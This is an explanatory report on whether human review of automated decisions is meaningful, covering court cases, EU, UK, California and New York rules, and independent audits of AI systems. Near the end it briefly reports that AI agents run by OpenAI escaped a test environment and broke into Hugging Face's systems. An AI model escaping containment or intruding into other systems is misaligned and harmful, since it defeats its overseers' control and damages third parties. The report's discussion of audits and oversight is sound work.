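SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. The company described its method only in general terms, treated the rest as a trade secret, and said its customers made the lending decisions.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. According to Biber, the adviser reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank would be unable to explain the score behind its decision, and the company that could explain it would not count as having made a decision.

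The ruling means that a lender's software vendor may be making decisions under Article 22, even if its contract describes the product as "decision support". The lender's officers may also need more than the power to disagree with the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* interprets the ruling's test as whether the automated step decisively shaped the result, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise.

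The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. If the lender's software is right 95% of the time, careful officers will confirm about 95% of its recommendations, but careless officers might confirm the same share. To show that its officers don't merely adopt the software's answer, the lender therefore needs evidence of how they reached their decisions.

### What Uber could not show

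In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what that evidence might look like in three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Biber, the court treated several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides, setting prices and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. One ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

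Uber said that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output. Another law firm, De Clercq, reports that a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021, partly because both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

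The appeal judges found too little evidence that anyone had followed the procedure, though it sounds better than many real ones, with two reviewers, extra information and the power to clear a driver. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the judges had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to suspended drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts. In its messages, Uber did not tell three of the four drivers what they had done wrong, and nothing showed that it had asked for their side. Uber also described such deactivations as automated in its own privacy statement.

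The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that this reversed the lower court's finding. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

An interview is modest evidence, because an interviewer can ignore the answers. The court was deciding whether a person had contributed to the decision, a lower standard than whether they would have caught a mistake. Still, the case shows that a written procedure may not be enough. If the lender can't produce records of its officers' work, a court may conclude that the work didn't happen.

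### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22, and did not tell them enough about those decisions, contrary to Article 13. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

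Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. According to the authority, the systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while blocked.

Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined policies "discontinued years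 ago". Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board said in October 2026 that there was no final court decision.

The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. It is also a better argument for a smaller fine than for finding no breach, because Article 22 protects each person individually. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so its size is little guide to how many drivers lost income or for how long.

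The fine is a weaker precedent for reviews in which people do take part. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, says that the decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". That is easier to prove than a review in which an employee took part but added nothing. Investigators can use system logs to show that software blocked an account before any employee opened it. If an employee did open it and click "confirm", investigators have to show that the employee contributed nothing to the decision. Other companies could respond to the fine by hiring people to click "confirm", which would leave regulators with harder cases.

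Article 22 may also cover decisions that nobody could realistically review one at a time. In a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the claimants argue that Uber breaks the ban when its software chooses which driver is offered each ride and sets the driver's pay. A person can't examine each of those decisions while a passenger waits. The claimants also argue that no exception applies. If they are right on both points, Uber would have to change how the system works.

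### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR's ban depends on how an organisation made a decision. The EU AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include most that assess people's creditworthiness and many used in hiring, education and public services.

Article 14 applies to the provider, which in the lender's case is the vendor. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

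Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Here the deployer is the lender. A loan officer with twenty seconds per file might have the competence and authority, but would have a good argument that the support was missing.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. Amendments that year gave most global companies until December 2027 to comply, according to McClune (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*. She complains that the law leaves unclear how companies should provide this oversight or how anyone will enforce it. The GDPR already applies, so the later date doesn't justify the lender postponing real review.

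*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that requiring awareness is not enough, partly because providers may think they only have to give notice. A vendor could add a sentence to the manual warning officers not to rely too heavily on the software, and do nothing more. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect such a warning to help much. In the Joint Research Centre's study, for instance, professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about discrimination.

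Another problem is that the AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider (here, the vendor) controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and fatigue, which the deployer (the lender) controls. The paper argues that deployers should have a matching duty wherever they control the causes. This is a plausible reading of Article 26, but the text isn't explicit.

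Enforcement is also difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Proving it usually takes many decisions and some agreement about which were correct. The paper suggests that courts will probably rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. It says that re-creating a workplace in an experiment would be too expensive for most cases. A seeded-error test would be much cheaper. Sixty files at six minutes each would take six hours of officers' time, plus the underwriters' time to prepare them.

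A law that mentions only automation bias could make decisions worse. A vendor worried about Article 14 might fill the screen with warnings that the recommendation could be wrong, which could lead officers to overturn more correct recommendations. The paper proposes that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. It also argues that Article 14 already requires more than awareness, because the article requires oversight to be effective. On that interpretation, a vendor could not defend its warnings without checking whether they worked.

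Some systems may not be subject to these duties, because a provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias makes this exception doubtful, since a person may adopt the output of a system that its provider regards only as support. The lender's vendor could not use the exception, because the AI Act always treats a system in a listed area as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

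Article 22 of the GDPR could apply even if the vendor and the lender complied fully with the AI Act. The vendor could build every required control and the lender could train every officer, but the officers could still base their decisions so heavily on the software that Article 22 applied.

### The UK and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour).

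The wording resembles the EU guidance, but failing the test has different consequences. The EU bans solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender whose human review fails the test might therefore be able to keep using its software. But it would break the law if it treated its decisions as human ones and so never offered these safeguards.

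California defines human involvement in more detail. Its privacy agency completed regulations in 2025 that cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. Much of lenders' data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law covers it, so the rules may matter more to employers and landlords.

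California's definition is the most useful of these tests for designing a review, because it specifies what the reviewer has to do. It also gives businesses a reason to claim human involvement, since those with a qualifying reviewer avoid the extra duties for automated decisions. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An officer could read every payslip, think about every recommendation, have full authority to change it, and still miss three-quarters of the errors.

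### Evidence a regulator could request

A regulator that suspects human review is only a formality can start with the time spent on each case. The lender's system should record when an officer opened a file and when they decided. The spread of times is more informative than the average, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens of instant approvals. If the lender says its officers read three documents in every file, that claim is false if half the decisions took under ten seconds.

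Such a figure can be hotly disputed, as in the case of the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Policyholders then sued in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), alleging that no doctor had properly reviewed their claims.

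Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and did not use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it may not describe the time anyone spent on a particular claim. It also doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can check the diagnosis code correctly in far less than a second. That is a reason to trust the rule, but the doctor has no role in applying it. If the insurer has promised that a doctor will judge whether treatment was medically necessary, 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctor did not read the patient's records. The right amount of time depends on what the organisation says the reviewer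 is doing.

The regulator should next request evidence of changed outcomes. The override rate alone can't show whether officers correct mistakes, so the regulator could have an independent underwriter judge a random sample of changed and unchanged decisions. It should also check the direction of the changes, because officers who only turn approvals into refusals offer little protection to applicants.

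The regulator also needs to know what the officer saw. The lender should be able to reproduce the officer's screen for a particular case and show which documents the officer opened. If the screen contained only a score and a "confirm" button, the officer had nothing else to base a decision on, and the lender would find it very hard to show that the score wasn't decisive.

Finally, the regulator can look for evidence that officers have the authority to depart from the software's output. A job description that grants this authority is a start, but instructions from managers, daily targets and how past overrides were treated are better evidence. The regulator could interview officers without their managers present and ask what happened the last time they disagreed with the software.

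Each kind of evidence is easy to fake by itself. A lender could make officers wait two minutes before the "confirm" button works, or set a quota for overrides. Faking a consistent set of records would be harder, because they would have to show that officers opened the relevant document, spent a believable time on it, gave a reason and changed the right decisions. Results from a seeded-error test would add the most, because they show whether the review catches mistakes. The laws don't explicitly require such a test, but a lender that has run one will have much better evidence than Uber had in Amsterdam.

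### Do these requirements make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when the system fails. Green would have an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency went ahead.

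The research on reviewers largely supports Green's first claim. Many reviewers follow wrong advice, but people who are better than the AI at a task often improve on it. His second claim, that oversight rules help bad systems gain acceptance, is harder to test because it would take evidence that agencies adopted systems they would have rejected without the promise of human review. The finding that people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its estimates fits this claim, but it comes from an experiment with students, not a study of government purchasing.

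The main counterargument is that even a weak requirement gives people something to enforce. Three of the Uber drivers won on this point in Amsterdam because the law required meaningful human involvement and Uber couldn't show it. Without that requirement, Uber could have admitted that software closed their accounts without facing a claim under Article 22. A human reviewer can also consider facts that the software never received, such as an explanation for an odd route or a missed payment.

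Green could fairly answer that the drivers had to go to court, and appeal, to prove that a promised review was empty. Most people who lose a loan or a job won't do that. His criticism applies much more strongly to rules that an organisation can satisfy by naming a reviewer than to rules that make it prove the review works. It is therefore a better argument for making the requirements stricter than for abolishing them.

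Green is also right to insist on justifying the system first, because some systems should not be used however good the reviewer is. For example, sentencing people by their faces would be unacceptable even if a judge confirmed each result.

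## Using independent audits and judging what they prove

So far, the lender has tested its own system. Its staff drew the samples, planted the errors and kept the records, and the lender benefits from a good result, so an applicant or a regulator may reasonably want an outsider to check. In an audit, someone other than the team that runs a system examines it against stated criteria.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding definition. It treats accountability as the purpose of an audit, so someone must act on the results or face consequences. Many audits of AI systems stop after measurement.

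### From scope to consequences

Suppose the lender hires an auditor. They first agree on the scope, meaning what the auditor will examine. If the scope covers only the software, the auditor will report its 5% error rate but miss the 160 errors a month that poor reviewers add.

Next, they need criteria for what result is good enough. For example, the auditor might require that no more than 9% of refusals be wrong and that officers catch at least 60% of seeded errors. The two sides should write these limits down before any testing. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a catch rate of 40% can call it "moderate", and nothing has to change.

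The auditor also needs access to the evidence, above all to the full list of applications. If the lender chooses which 300 files to hand over, the findings will mostly reflect that choice. It is better for the auditor to check the list for gaps, by comparing it with the payments and refusal letters the lender sent out, and then draw the sample.

The auditor can use the tests the lender already runs, but should redo some of them from scratch. If the lender's underwriters share a mistaken idea of what counts as a wrong refusal, the auditor won't discover it by reading their spreadsheet, but might by having its own underwriters judge 100 of the files.

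The published report should give the software version, the dates, the number of cases, what data were missing and the auditor's fee, so that another expert can check it for mistakes. Somebody also has to act on the result. The contract can name the manager who must respond, set a deadline, and specify which results require the lender to suspend the system.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some randomly selected plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.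 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. It is still the best reason to ask who picked an AI auditor and whether anyone rechecks the auditor's work. A single lender can't set up a central fund, but a regulator or a trade association could.

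### What the auditor examined

When a vendor says an auditor has examined its product, the buyer should ask what kind of audit it was. An outcome audit examines what happened to people, for instance by comparing refusal or error rates between groups. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the company's help, as when researchers compare the interest rates borrowers paid with how often they defaulted. An outcome audit can show that a group fares badly without showing why.

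A system audit examines the software, its data and the people who use it. The auditor might trace wrong refusals to misread payslips, or find that officers can't open the documents they are supposed to check, and the lender can then fix these problems. But the findings apply only to the version examined, and an auditor who never compares groups of applicants may approve a system that treats one group badly.

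An audit of management processes, like the one behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, checks whether an organisation follows its own procedures. A lender with a catch rate of 25% could pass, as long as it had assigned someone to measure the rate and that person had recorded it.

### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of commercial AI systems for bias. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

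The law requires an audit of outcomes by race, ethnicity and sex, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84.

US employers usually compare this figure with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

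The ratio of 0.84 looks acceptable but is uncertain. With only 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.14. Missing data can shift the ratio too. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants who didn't state their sex, the law would let the auditor leave them out of the calculation as long as the report states how many were left out.

| Sex of the 20 unrecorded applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
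|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 42 of 100 (42%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.84 |
| Ten women, ten men | 42 of 110 (38%) | 50 of 110 (45%) | 0.84 |
| All women | 42 of 120 (35%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.70 |
| All men | 42 of 100 (42%) | 50 of 120 (42%) | 0.99 |

The ratio would fall below 0.8 if the 20 included just six rejected women and no men. The last row shows that the complete data could also reveal almost equal treatment of the two groups. All 20 are unlikely to belong to one group, but the auditor can't assume an even split either, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their sex or race.

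Even with complete data, an impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks suitable people. An employer that chose candidates by lottery would have ratios close to 1.

The calculation for tools that give scores can also miss disparities among the people an employer selects. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women are above the median. The ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

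### Who published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, five months after the law took effect. The students found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using the same software, therefore, only one might need an audit. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can say that its recruiters also consider other things. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer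 is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty under the law is about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. That may mean that most tools treat groups fairly equally, or that employers with bad results didn't publish them.

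### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined the audits more closely in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The city kept no central list, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had published an audit.

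About 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unrecorded applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants and the tool selected s of them, and x further applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

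The lower end of the range assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all, and the upper end assumes that it selected them all. In audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. They concede that the pessimistic assumption is unlikely, so the 70% is best read as showing how little the audits rule out.

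Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some of those reports, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so an audit that uses them would find little bias in any tool.

Even when an audit uses real records, the auditor may pool them from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports published by different companies. Pooling hides important differences between employers, because each one decides what score a candidate needs.

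The audits also showed signs of carelessness or confusion. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, so it can't be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for.

However, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were higher, because one audit can contain dozens of them. The law therefore made some unequal results public, but didn't require anyone to explain or correct them. One auditor nevertheless announced that tools had "passed", even when most applicants' groups were unknown, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor failed a tool.

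### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. Candidates are poorly placed to complain because they rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the Comptroller's staff rang the city's information line with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The staff also re-examined 32 companies' published audits that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, and they found at least 17 potential ones. According to DCI Consulting's *NY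 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the auditors' independence. (DCI sells audits under the law, including some of those with the duplicated results.)

Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the gap still shows that a regulator can look at an audit and miss what a more careful reader finds. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures for complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

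The department gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner in 2026. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells employers to expect more aggressive enforcement, with automated decisions among the priorities. In May, a council member introduced *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online portal for complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection laws. The council also ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but that law doesn't change the audits or set a pass mark for them.

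Federal changes may weaken the audits further. The legal news service Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to scrapping decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. If these are the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, as seems likely, employers would lose the main benchmark for interpreting an impact ratio. The commission has also voted to propose ending the workforce reports from which New York City takes its race and sex categories, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. The city could write the benchmark and the categories into its own law.

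### Two audits that changed something

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

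Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen from 35% to 17% at IBM, from 34% to 4% at Face++ and from 21% to under 2% at Microsoft. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, and found error rates of 31% and 22% for the same group.

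That comparison suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they might have been improving too. The three companies might also have prepared for photographs much like the ones in the test. Still, their products were measurably better on the same pictures, and nobody can show a similar improvement in New York's hiring tools.

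The second case involved Dutch student grants. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and the government agency DUO investigated those it suspected of lying about their address. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help decide whom to check, sometimes by visiting their homes. Younger students, vocational students and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores. The score didn't use ethnic origin, but in 2023 journalists reported that students from migrant families made up a strikingly large share of those accused.

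The education minister then ordered an outside investigation. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the government apologised. A Dutch nonprofit, Algorithm Audit, later examined the scoring in more detail, using figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Its analysis covered more than 250,000 students and confirmed that those of non-European origin had been more likely to receive high scores. In November 2024, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

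Both audits had complete information about who belonged to which group, which most of New York's audits lack. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled every photograph themselves. The Dutch auditors obtained existing group figures from an official source, without asking each student. New York's auditors mostly have to work with what applicants chose to enter on a form.

The results also reached someone who could fix the problem and had a strong reason to. The face-analysis companies controlled their own software and didn't want a rival to look better. The Dutch minister was responsible for the agency, answered to parliament and could judge the findings against discrimination law. In New York, by contrast, the employer must publish the results but often rents a tool it can't alter. The vendor could alter the tool but has no duties under the law.

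Independence explains less of the difference. The companies did not commission the face-analysis audit, but the Dutch government paid for an investigation of its own agency, and the findings were still damning. By then the government was under heavy public pressure, unlike an employer commissioning a routine annual audit.

These cases became well known because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often audits lead to change. The Dutch case also came very late, after the agency had used the score for eleven years, and journalists, not an auditor, first raised concerns.

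### Meeting a standard without serving its purpose

Jin and colleagues show how writing a proper standard for auditors, a natural response to New York's problems, can go wrong in a field with more serious consequences than hiring. US crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA samples that may mix material from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the DNA evidence fits one explanation, such as that the defendant contributed to the sample, than another. STRmix, one of the two leading products, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025, according to its makers.

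A laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, partly to establish the range of samples for which it works acceptably. Results get less reliable when, for example, more people contributed to the sample. Two federal courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

In 2020, a standards body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for this testing, called ASB 018. Jin and colleagues compared it with five publicly available test reports. All five could be read as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. Laboratories were supposed to limit their use of the software in light of the failures they observed, but in their reports they avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They were also supposed to test the whole process, including the analyst's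 choices, but they mostly tested the software. They also left out details an outsider would need to check the results.

The wording of the standard made this possible. It required laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, and a laboratory can consider something without testing it. It did not define key terms. It also treated each requirement separately, so a laboratory could report its errors in one place without connecting them to a limit on use.

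Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may do more than it writes down. The laboratories also wanted to use the software they were testing, so many people wouldn't call the testing independent. But judges do rely on the standard. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with it in favour of admitting the evidence. A weak standard can therefore do more harm than having no standard, because a lawyer who might have questioned the testing now has to argue against a certificate.

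The lender can apply this lesson by writing specific criteria for its own auditor, such as "The auditor shall place at least 60 seeded errors in the ordinary queue and report how many the officers corrected." An auditor could satisfy a vaguer criterion, such as "The auditor shall consider the performance of reviewers," with a paragraph of general remarks. The criteria should also state what happens if results are poor, such as a ban on automatic refusals for any type of applicant for which the error rate exceeds 10%.

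### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because it may reveal trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much that access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model's internals each could access, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had.

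The answer depended on the task. When the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, asking more questions and having more computing capacity helped more than seeing inside the model. Another task was to detect when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Success depended mainly on access to the model's internal workings. To detect lies by four large language models, the auditor needed to see one internal layer, but seeing more didn't always help.

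The first two tasks used small, artificial models, so the figures won't carry over to a bank's software. But the result suggests that an auditor who wants to compare refusal rates can accept a vendor's secrecy in return for thousands of test applications, unless the auditor suspects that the vendor is faking its answers.

An audit's time and scope also limit what it can prove. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could therefore confirm or correct parts of the company's account,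 but they were unlikely to find problems that the questions didn't cover.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

An auditor of a company like OpenAI has to judge claims about models the public can't use and research the company won't publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his colleagues propose giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information. The auditors would check the company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Brundage and his colleagues argue that publishing more information wouldn't be enough on its own, because some information is legitimately secret and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

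The proposal grades audits on four "assurance levels", according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, which is roughly the best of what companies already allow. At the highest, they would monitor a company continuously and be able to detect attempts to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues want the lowest level to be a baseline for all frontier developers, and want the most advanced developers to reach the next level soon. A graded scale would at least stop companies from describing a six-day visit and a year of full access in the same terms. But it is still a proposal, and the top level would need methods that don't yet exist.

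Two AI companies have moved some way towards independent audits. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

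METR published its first major findings from this access on 5 November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster improvement is a safety concern because it leaves a company less time to test each model. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

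An evaluator that publishes such a disagreement with its host shows some independence. Outsiders could not have made this finding, since it rested on internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. That may be a good reason, but it means readers can't check the estimate and have to rely on METR's judgement, much as a loan applicant has to rely on an officer's word that somebody read the file. METR helped by stating how important the missing evidence was, because readers can't judge that from the redactions alone.

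Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This reasoning leaves the disagreement about the present unresolved, even though the timing might suggest that METR's report forced the admission.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR can publish its findings but can't order changes, and its access depends on an agreement with the company. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access. A government could reduce the conflict by making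 access a legal right and authorizing an official body to read the redacted passages and act on them.

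## Keeping records and letting people challenge decisions

An audit examines a sample, so most people wronged by a system will get a second look only if they ask. Suppose Maria applies to the lender for $9,000 to buy a van. Her payslip shows she earns $800 a week, or about $3,470 a month, but the software reads it as $800 a month. It recommends refusal, and a loan officer confirms. Six months later Maria complains to an ombudsman, who asks the lender what happened. The lender's answer depends on what it recorded at the time.

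### What the record needs

| If the lender didn't keep | The ombudsman can't find out |
|---|---|
| The input: the payslip, and the figures the software took from it | Whether the software misread the payslip or Maria entered the wrong income |
| The model version and the approval threshold that day | Whether the software had a fault, because the vendor has since updated it and the new version reads the payslip correctly |
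| The output: the recommendation and any score | Whether the software recommended refusal or the officer overruled an approval |
| What the officer saw, including which documents they opened | Whether the officer had the payslip or only a summary giving the wrong income |
| The time the officer spent | Whether the officer could have read the payslip before confirming |
| Any change to the recommendation, and the reason | Whether the officer added a judgement of their own, and what it rested on |

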